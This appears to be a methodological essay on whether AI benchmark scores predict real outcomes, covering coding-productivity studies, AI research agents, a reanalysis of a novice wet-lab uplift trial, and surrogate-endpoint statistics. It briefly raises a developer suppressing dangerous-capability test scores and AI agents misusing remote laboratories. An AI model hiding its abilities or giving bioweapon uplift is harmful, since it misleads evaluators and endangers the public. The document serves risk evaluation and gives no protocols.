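The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The maintainers' standards may also be too high for judging whether AI can speed up its own development. A script that runs one experiment doesn't have to meet the style rules of a public library, so the benchmark may be more accurate for research code than the 24-point gap suggests.

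### From code to software that people use

Even a patch that a maintainer accepts is only a small part of a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because same-year developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

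| What they measured | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The dash is there because agents working alone can't publish a release. Adding the columns gives a total gain of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases.

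Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks elsewhere, since people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when to publish. They fitted a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If $g_k$ is the output of stage $k$ as a multiple of its level before AI, the standard form of such a model with their fitted values is

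$$g_{k+1}=\left(0.75\,g_k^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Applying five steps of this formula to the 3.28-fold increase in lines of code with autocomplete gives a 9% gain in releases, close to the 10% in the table. An unlimited supply of code would raise the gain only to about 9.5%, because human effort at the later stages would still limit releases. That limit can rise if AI also helps with the later stages. Agents that worked alongside developers increased releases by 20%, which fits Demirer and colleagues' view that agents provide such help.

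The gain may shrink less between commits and releases than the table implies. A percentage change in releases can be measured only for developers who were already publishing them, and only 2,800 of some 17,300 Claude Code adopters were doing so. They are probably more active than average, and AI had less effect on active developers. For the most active quarter, agents working alongside them increased commits by 62% rather than 109%. That is still three times the gain in releases, and Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern at every level of activity.

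People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. The rise for AI agents was 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

App stores provide a rougher check on whether anyone uses the extra software. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. Downloads of new apps were also flat on Google's Android store and fell for Chrome extensions. These figures cover whole markets rather than the developers in the main study, so they can't show what happened to any one person's work. The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more time for apps than before.

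More code can also create more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As of May 2026, their individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

These findings provide some support for using benchmarks to predict the direction of change in real work. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so a better model led to more coding activity. The findings don't give a direct estimate for AI companies, whose internal software Demirer and colleagues didn't study.

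### Research questions without an answer key

Most tests of AI research give a model a number to improve, such as a program's speed, because a computer can then score the result. Researchers also have to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an idea.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills with questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model usage and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

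The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer criticized an agent for concluding that no useful signals existed after the few it tested failed.

The agents had started with reasonable ideas, often close to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model usage. They also sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one over about 15 rounds, for many of the reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the experiments.

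Here, task selection made benchmark scores a poor guide to real work. Benchmarks that include only tasks with a fixed measure of success don't test the judgement that these agents lacked. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's coauthors gave a median 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Of the 11 who predicted how the engineering would go, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

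Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software and saw similar failures, which makes it less likely that one faulty set-up caused them. The original researchers had worked for months, and nobody tested whether a skilled researcher would have written an acceptable paper in six days.

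Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much AI progress depends on this kind of research rather than on improving well-defined measures. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that its models are already good at such work. If Anthropic is right, a model could greatly speed up AI development while still failing Kirgis and colleagues' test.

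### A 52-fold speed-up and the pace of a whole company

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, in which the model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

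Yet in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. It put the model's research abilities on a par with those of its stronger model Mythos 5, but said Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. This is also Anthropic's own assessment.

Both statements can be true because the exercise measures how much faster one piece of code runs, while the threshold concerns how much faster the whole field or company advances because of AI. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up in real training. It considers the exercise more useful for comparing models with each other and with a person.

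Even a real 52-fold gain would have a limited effect if it covered only part of the work. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Making a tenth of the work 52 times as fast would speed up the whole by only 11%, and making half of it that fast would slightly less than double the overall speed. The bottleneck would then be whatever AI hasn't sped up, such as deciding which experiments to run or waiting for computing power. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, as its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold figure overstates the true gain in productivity.

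Employees' own estimates are also high. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the staff overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, it would be about 2.7 times, but the error may differ with different people and tools. METR (2026), which ran its own survey on AI use that spring, regards such surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

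Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to real research. Its agents worked on how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, and were scored on what share of the performance gap between the two models they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. People had chosen the measure, and a high score on it didn't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

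The results of Anthropic's test of research judgement depend heavily on the choice of cases. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor decision, and had Claude models propose a next step without seeing what came later. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore can't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, but it is useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on the same 129 moments.

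Outsiders can check little of this. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic shared some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration in a private document. Other researchers would need those results and the test scores of the models in use at the time to find out whether the scores predict acceleration.

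## Finding out why a proxy and a trial disagree

When a model beats experts on a test but barely helps novices in a laboratory, the two results alone don't show why. The model may have given bad advice. Users may have asked poor questions and ignored good answers, or they may have lacked manual skill. The trial may have had a flaw, or the test may have measured something the task didn't need. The explanation matters for safety because the next model might fix bad advice, but better advice would do little for users who lack manual skill.

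### Following people through the task

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can find where people dropped out and read the model's output just before that point.

1. Split the realistic task into stages, each with a result that someone can check in the records, such as a materials order, a notebook entry or a laboratory measurement.
2. Count how many people entered and passed each stage, in both groups. Whoever does the counting shouldn't know who eventually succeeded.
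3. For the stages with the heaviest losses, recover what users asked, what facts they gave the model and what it advised.
4. Compare the advice with what each person did. Correct advice that someone followed without success suggests a problem with the physical work or the trial's materials. Correct advice that someone didn't follow suggests a problem with the user.
5. Where the advice was wrong, have an expert rewrite the question with all the relevant facts and put it to the same model again. If the answer is now right, the user's question was at least part of the problem. If it's still wrong, the model probably lacked the ability.
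6. Check whether the proxy included anything like the stage that failed.

Another reason to look at single stages is statistical. So few people finish a whole sequence that one or two lucky participants can swing the result, as Active Site points out. By a rough calculation, a trial with 76 people in each group would detect a 1.4-fold gain more than three times in four if success rose from 50% to 70%, but only about one time in ten if it rose from 6.6% to 9.2%.

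### Recounting the cloning task

Cloning was the obvious task to examine first in the Active Site trial, because it was the only one where the model group did worse than the internet group. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, but struggled to get correct answers about DNA sequences.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. The team rebuilt participants' timelines from the trial's records and read their conversations with the models. The reanalysis began with the choice of DNA fragments. Participants had to build two plasmids (rings of DNA) from a bank of 15 linear and two circular fragments. Both plasmids used the same circular fragment, and each needed one particular linear fragment joined to it by a technique called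 Golden Gate assembly. Someone who picked one fragment of each type at random had a 1 in 30 chance of being right.

This step was well suited to diagnosing the disagreement because anyone who got it wrong could not succeed later, and the notebooks recorded what people chose. It also needed no manual skill, and a model given the sequences should have been able to work out the answer.

The trial's original coding made choosing the right materials look easy. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those were coded as having requested the right ones. Only 12 made the correct plasmids, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded everyone by the fragments and method used in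 their last assembly attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People who passed | Lost at this stage | Share of those remaining who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 of 77 | 17 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 | 88% |
| Produced the correct plasmids | 12 | 17 | 41% |

The new coding raises the number of people who failed by choosing badly from four to 31 and lowers the number who failed at the bench from 44 to 17. The success rate for the hands-on work rises from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%). Most of the failures originally attributed to bench work were planning errors, which better advice could have prevented.

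The old coding probably affects another result. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. If those rates also included requests with spare fragments, they don't measure how often each group knew which fragments to use.

### How far to trust the 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", because the 29 people who planned correctly were not a random sample of the participants. That group may have been more careful or better at biology than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench as well. Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right fragments and method.

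Coding by the last attempt can also distort the figure. People who succeeded presumably stopped, so their last attempt was always a workable one. Someone who tried the right fragments, failed at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. If ten of the 31 had done this, the hands-on rate would fall to 12 of 39, or 31%. Someone who found the right combination in the final week had little time to practise but still counts as a bench failure, which makes the rate too low. With only 29 people, chance alone leaves a range of about 26% to 59%.

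A rough calculation shows how much the planning errors could have lowered the success rate. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77, or 32%, would then have completed the cloning, compared with 18% of the internet group. If the 31 who made planning errors had been only half as successful at the bench as the others, the figure would be about 24%. Correct advice might therefore have produced a real gain in cloning, but more than half of the people who reached the bench would still have failed there, perhaps for lack of manual skill.

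These counts cover only the model group. To explain why the models made no difference, researchers would need the same recount for the internet group. If its members chose wrong fragments about as often, the models were no better than a search engine at this step. If they chose wrong fragments less often, the models made participants worse at it.

### Bad advice or bad questions

When a participant used the wrong fragments, the notebooks can't show whether the model was at fault, because the participant might have ignored correct advice. The transcripts record the models' advice, which was frequently wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

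The people with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but their belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique helped more than reading about it, and would fit with the losses that remain in hands-on lab work.

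The evidence that users were at fault is weaker. If people did poorly because they used the models too little, heavier users should have done better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, heavier use had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). This doesn't rule out badly worded questions, which heavy users could also have asked.

The user's mistakes are also hard to separate from the model's. A novice who asks which fragments to use without pasting in the sequences has asked something nobody could answer. A better model would ask for the sequences rather than guess. Handling poor questions therefore matters for uplift, but a question set written by experts hardly tests it. This may partly explain why models scored so much higher alone than novices did with their help, even on the same written test.

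### Giving the old prompts to new models

Transcript replay means sending a newer model the messages that participants sent to an older one and grading its answers. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts. These models recommend the right fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones, and they handle low-quality prompts much more robustly. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

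This is good evidence that one obstacle has shrunk, but models are still unreliable at cloning. On *BenchBench-Cloning*, which asks for complete protocols, the best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced a working one in only 27% of its attempts in October 2026. Many of those tasks are harder than the trial's, with traps such as cutting sites that a chemical modification of the DNA can block. Given ten attempts at each task, Astra produced at least one working protocol for 72% of the tasks. A user who can recognise a working protocol would therefore get much more from the model than a novice who takes the first answer.

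Replay has advantages over another trial. It uses questions in novices' own words, costs little, and can be repeated for every release. It also gives each model its own score, which the trial couldn't do. Graders should not know which model wrote each answer. The old models should answer again alongside the new ones, in case today's graders are stricter or more lenient than the original ones.

The main weakness of replaying a novice's messages to another model is that the conversation would have gone differently with that model. Suppose a novice asked which fragments to use, got a wrong answer, and spent the next ten messages asking why the reaction had failed. If the new model answers the first question correctly, that answer can be graded fairly, but its answers to the next ten messages can't, because the novice would never have sent them. Those later answers are still useful for testing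 whether a model that sees the original exchange notices the mistake in it.

A replay also can't show whether the novice would have believed the better answer, understood it, or carried it out properly. A newer model may have an unfair advantage if its training data included the trial's paper, which has been public since February 2026.

A small new trial could deal with most of these problems, although it wouldn't measure how well people do the laboratory work. Choosing fragments requires only a computer, so researchers could recruit new novices, give half of them a 2026 model, and record which fragments and method they settle on. With about 76 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%.

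The reason for the disagreement affects what governments should guard against. The SecureBio and RAND team argues in the reanalysis, as quoted in Turner's *November 2026 links* (2026), that if hands-on skill really is an insurmountable barrier, the field should worry more about insiders and about AI agents misusing contract research companies or remotely operated laboratories. If bad advice was the main barrier, novices with better models deserve more attention.

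### Making test items from located failures

Once researchers know which step people failed at, they can test later models on that step. An item for the fragment step would contain the bank of sequences, the goal and a novice's original message, with no answer options. A computer could check the fragments and method the model chose. A second version would reword the message as an expert would write it, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much the model depends on a skilled user. The mid-2025 models should do badly on the first version. If they do well, the item doesn't capture what went wrong in the trial.

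*BenchBench-Cloning* shows that this can work on a larger scale. Its 50 protocol tasks come from real laboratory notebooks, and a simulator runs each submitted protocol to check whether it produces the right DNA. The benchmark also shows why a grader has to look for what is missing. One of its separate design tasks called for five DNA constructs. Models submitted 39 sets, and the first four constructs were correct in 38 of them, but none of the 39 included the fifth, a control needed to interpret the experiment.

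The developers sort failed protocols by the first error that blocks them. This is a sensible way to find common faults, such as pairs of primers (short pieces of DNA that start the copying) that don't work together, but it can't show whether the rest of the protocol would have worked. Likewise, the trial couldn't show whether anyone who chose the wrong fragments would have succeeded at the remaining steps. Correcting the first error by hand and letting the attempt continue would solve this problem.

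New items also wear out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, while a set of harder ones still separates models. They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version of it, the information from an item is

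$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the model's chance of passing and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item that a model passes half the time gives about 13 times as much information as an equally sharp one that it passes 98% of the time. If 2026 models now choose the right fragments almost every time, that item will barely distinguish between them. It could still expose a weaker model, and the version in a novice's wording may stay informative for longer.

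Researchers who write new items about the failures they found in a trial risk fitting the test too closely to that trial. The test will account for those failures because they wrote it with those failures in mind. They can only find out whether the new items predict anything by checking them against a trial they haven't yet seen.

### When the real result is better than the score

A model can also do better in a trial than on the proxy. In *ABC-Bench*, the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three real experiments, a better record than the model had in simulation. The developers suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator available to it. In the real experiments, they showed it each error message until its script ran, and it usually fixed the fault in one try. Most of the errors were trivial, such as the wrong name for a type of plate. Three successes in three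 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, so the difference may be partly luck. Even so, anyone who relied on the simulated score could have ruled out an ability that the model showed once it was given the error messages.

| What the records show | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, although the user supplied the facts | The model lacks a skill that the proxy doesn't test | Turn the exchange into an item with no answer options |
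| Wrong advice that becomes right when an expert rewrites the question | The user's prompts, and a model that guesses instead of asking | Repeat the step on computers with practised novices |
| Right advice that the user didn't follow | The user couldn't tell good advice from bad | Give the same advice to people with some training |
| Right advice, followed, and the work failed | Manual skill, or faulty materials | Have skilled staff repeat the work with the same supplies |
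| Similar losses in both groups at every stage | No real effect, or too few people to see one | Add people at a stage that about half of them pass |
| A better result in reality than on the proxy | Weaker tools or less feedback in the test | Rerun the proxy with the feedback a real user would give |

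## Estimating predictive validity from a few expensive studies

Reading transcripts can explain why one trial turned out as it did, but predicting the next trial's result from a test score requires comparing scores with outcomes across several models. Each comparison takes an expensive study, and only a handful exist in biology, so the conclusions depend heavily on how well researchers handle very small samples.

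### What counts as one anchor

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues mixed models freely, so the whole trial supplies only one anchor. More participants would have made that anchor more precise but would not have added a second one.

The study by Zhang and colleagues has the same limit, and only 11% of its participants used Claude Opus 4, the newest model available. Its eight task sets allow a comparison across tasks. Five question sets have published scores both for models alone and for novices who used models, and a rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the two. With only five points, the true value could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.95. Even a precise correlation would only show which tasks models help with, but a developer wants to know which models help more.

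One trial can supply several anchors if it tests several models and assigns each participant to only one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), for example, researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Tested alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers conclude that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predict such failures.

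Several anchors may also contain less information than their number suggests. Models from one company share training data and methods, so if a score overstates how much one of them helps people, it probably overstates the others too. If the errors of $n$ models have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

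independent models. With $\rho=0.5$, six models from one company count as about 1.7.

A test can also rank successive models correctly by uplift without measuring anything related to it. Vaccaro and colleagues list published uplift ratios, including three from Anthropic's tests of reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Any test on which newer Claude models do better, even a test of French grammar, would put these three in the right order.

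### How little a few anchors say

Suppose test scores and uplift have a correlation of 0.8 across five models. The usual way to put a confidence interval around this correlation, $r$, is the Fisher transformation, which converts it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal.

1. Convert $r$ to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. For 0.8, this gives 1.099.
2. Calculate the standard error, $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For five models, it is 0.707.
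3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. The interval for $z$ runs from −0.287 to 2.485.
4. Convert both ends back with $r=\frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$. The interval for the correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99.

So five models with an impressive correlation are consistent with an almost perfect proxy and with one that points slightly the wrong way.

| Number of independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
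|---|---|
| 3 | No interval, because the formula divides by zero |
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 27 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

The three Claude models with published results for both the Virology Capabilities Test and critical failures in experts' protocols are a real example of the first row. The correlation between the two is −0.89, so higher test scores went with fewer critical failures, as hoped. Under the usual assumptions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time.

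Predicting the outcome for one new model is even harder. Let $s$ be the typical distance of the anchors from a line fitted through them. For a new model in the middle of their range, the 95% prediction interval is about ±2.4$s$ with ten anchors, ±3.5$s$ with five and ±14.7$s$ with three. New frontier models usually score above all the earlier ones, which widens the interval further. With five evenly spaced anchors, it grows to ±4.6$s$ for a model one step above the highest.

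### Noisy outcomes and similar models

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models. Noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

If the true correlation between the test and the trial is 0.8, and the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the trial 0.5, the expected observed correlation is $0.8\times\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.54$.

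A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a laboratory trial. Suppose the share of novices who finish with a model's help averages 10% across models, with a true standard deviation of four percentage points. With 75 people per model, sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the reliability is 0.57. If each model also has its own control group of 75, reliability falls to 0.40. The published ratios seem noisy too. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two Anthropic trials of planning to acquire a bioweapon, although chance may not explain the whole difference.

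Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but they need to know those reliabilities. In the example, if the trial's reliability might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the corrected correlation ranges from 0.68 to 1.03, and the upper end is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Studying only the best models weakens the correlation in another way, called range restriction. If the models in the sample vary $u$ times as much on the proxy as all the models of interest, the correlation becomes

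$$r_{\text{restricted}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the scores vary half as much. The range of scores does narrow by roughly this much in practice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o1 scored 35%, while the leading models of spring 2026 with available scores fell between about 48% and 57%. A narrower range also lowers the trial's reliability, because it leaves less real variation in the outcome.

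The opposite mistake is to add very weak models. This raises the correlation, but a test that separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may not separate two models from 2026, which is the comparison a developer has to make.

For these reasons, the slope of the fitted line and the size of its prediction errors are more useful than the correlation. On average, choosing models by their test scores and noise in the trial both leave the slope unchanged. Noise in the test makes the slope flatter, by about 10% when the test's reliability is 0.9.

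### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a well-developed theory for this problem. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as a stroke. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome, depending on the field.

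Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, trace the formal theory to criteria that Prentice published in 1989. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, it has to affect the true outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the true outcome. The fourth criterion is the demanding one. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment a patient received must carry no further information about the outcome:

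$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

Here $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ is the surrogate and $T$ is the true outcome. For AI, this would mean that two models with the same virology score help novices equally, regardless of who built them.

The criteria are hard to use, even in medicine. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that single trials usually lack the statistical power to check the fourth criterion. A small trial may find no leftover effect of treatment because it could not have detected one. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not meet the second criterion, because it found no clear effect of AI access on the main outcome, which leaves no effect for a score to explain.

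Later methods separate two kinds of association, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) calls patient-level and trial-level surrogacy. Patient-level surrogacy means that people with a better surrogate result also have a better final outcome. Surrogacy is trial-level when treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. Only trial-level surrogacy lets researchers predict a new treatment's effect on the final outcome.

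Breast cancer has an example of each. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable tumour left after pre-surgery drug treatment had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments' effects on the tumour explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on these later events (a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.03). In eight trials of a different treatment, given after surgery, effects on survival without disease predicted effects on overall survival well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Using that surrogate could roughly halve the wait for results, since it takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

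In a trial of an AI model, access to the model corresponds to the treatment, and the participants correspond to the patients. A benchmark is an awkward match for a surrogate endpoint because it measures the model before any participant uses it. It is more like a laboratory test of a drug's strength than a reading taken from a patient. The benchmark score is the same for every participant who uses the model, so a trial of a single model cannot show how the score relates to success. Something each participant does, such as writing a plan or choosing DNA fragments on a computer, is closer to a surrogate endpoint. Researchers could find a strong link between good plans and laboratory success in one trial and still not know whether a model that improves plans improves laboratory work.

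### Why a good correlate can fail

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for why a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes but not the effects of treatments, and all three have counterparts in AI testing.

A treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug can shrink tumours but also poison patients. Similarly, a new model may answer more virology questions correctly but also be more encouraging about users' unworkable ideas, so its score rises while novices do no better.

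The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. Healthier patients do better on both, whatever drug they take. Participants who are good at biology will write better plans and succeed more often in the lab, with or without AI. Across models, general progress raises benchmark scores and practical usefulness together. But a developer that trains specifically on virology questions can raise the score without making the model more useful. SecureBio worries about the reverse, that a company will suppress performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's ability keeps growing.

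Finally, people may act on the surrogate. Doctors who see tumour left after the first drug often prescribe more aggressive treatment, which can cancel the difference between a better and a worse first drug. Similarly, developers add filters in response to high scores. A comparison of released products might then find that the highest-scoring models help novices least with dangerous work, even if the test measures ability perfectly. To avoid this, a validation trial must use versions without the added safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did.

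### From a correlation to a cut-off

A correlation alone still doesn't determine what score should change a decision. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes the explicit rules that Germany's drug assessment institute, IQWiG, uses. Under these rules, a surrogate is valid if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is below 0.7. By the Fisher formula, even a surrogate with an observed correlation of 0.95 would need about 15 trials to qualify as valid. For the cases in between, IQWiG suggests using the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the true outcome.

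*Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* calculates one for cancer of the oesophagus. The surrogate is the hazard ratio for relapse or death ($HR_{RFS}$), and the true outcome is the hazard ratio for death alone ($HR_{OS}$). In both, a value below 1 favours the treatment. The fitted line is

$$\ln HR_{OS}=0.868\,\ln HR_{RFS}+0.070$$

The line alone predicts a survival benefit whenever $HR_{RFS}$ is below about 0.92. But the data come from a limited number of hospitals, and the prediction limits around the line are so wide that the upper limit falls below 1 only when $HR_{RFS}$ is under 0.703. Allowing for uncertainty therefore raises the required reduction from 8% to 30%.

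The same calculation works for a safety test, but it uses the opposite end of the plausible range. Medical regulators want to avoid approving a useless drug, so they check that the least favourable plausible effect is still a benefit. A developer that wants to rule out danger has to check that the largest plausible uplift is still tolerable. Its *rule-out score* is the highest test score at which the upper prediction limit for uplift stays below the level it has decided to tolerate. With few anchors, that score will be much lower than the score at which the fitted line reaches the tolerated level, and it may not exist.

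### Getting more from the same studies

Pooling tasks makes each anchor more precise. Hong and colleagues did this within one trial. Across trials, a hierarchical model could describe the uplift from model $j$ on task $k$ as

$$y_{jk}=\alpha_k+\beta x_j+u_j+\varepsilon_{jk}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the average uplift on that task, $x_j$ is the model's proxy score relative to the average and $\beta$ is the slope. The term $u_j$ is how far the model departs from the line on every task, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is everything else. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ each have a standard deviation of five points, one task places a model with an error of 7.1 points and five tasks with an error of 5.5. No number of tasks brings it below five, because only further models can average out $u$. The models also have to differ. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* contrasts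 this work with ordinary meta-analysis, which combines trials to sharpen a single average. Ten trials of equally capable models would give an excellent average and no slope.

Prediction-powered inference is useful when researchers have a cheap measurement for many cases and an expensive one for a random few. Suppose $N$ cases have only the cheap measurement $f$, and $n$ others have both $f$ and the expensive measurement $Y$. The estimate of the average expensive result is

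$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-f_j\right)$$

The first term is the average result of the cheap measurement, and the second corrects for that measurement's average error. For example, suppose a program can grade every answer in a set of replayed transcripts, but experts have time to grade only some of them. The program accepts 70% of 1,000 answers. On 100 other answers, it accepts 72% and experts accept 60%. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%. If the program and the experts disagree about 16 of those 100 answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with nearly 10 using the experts' grades alone. Experts would have to grade about 44 more answers to get the same improvement without the program. If a program disagrees with experts very often, using it can make the estimate worse, and researchers should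 then give the cheap measurement less weight.

The method could also make the estimate from a small laboratory trial more precise. Researchers could have 500 novices do a computer exercise, then invite a random 75 of them into the laboratory. A patient-level association is useful here because both measurements come from the same people using the same model. If the two results had a correlation of 0.5, the exercise would reduce the variance of the laboratory estimate by at most a quarter. The method doesn't work for a new model that nobody has tested in a laboratory, because the correction has to come from cases with both measurements.

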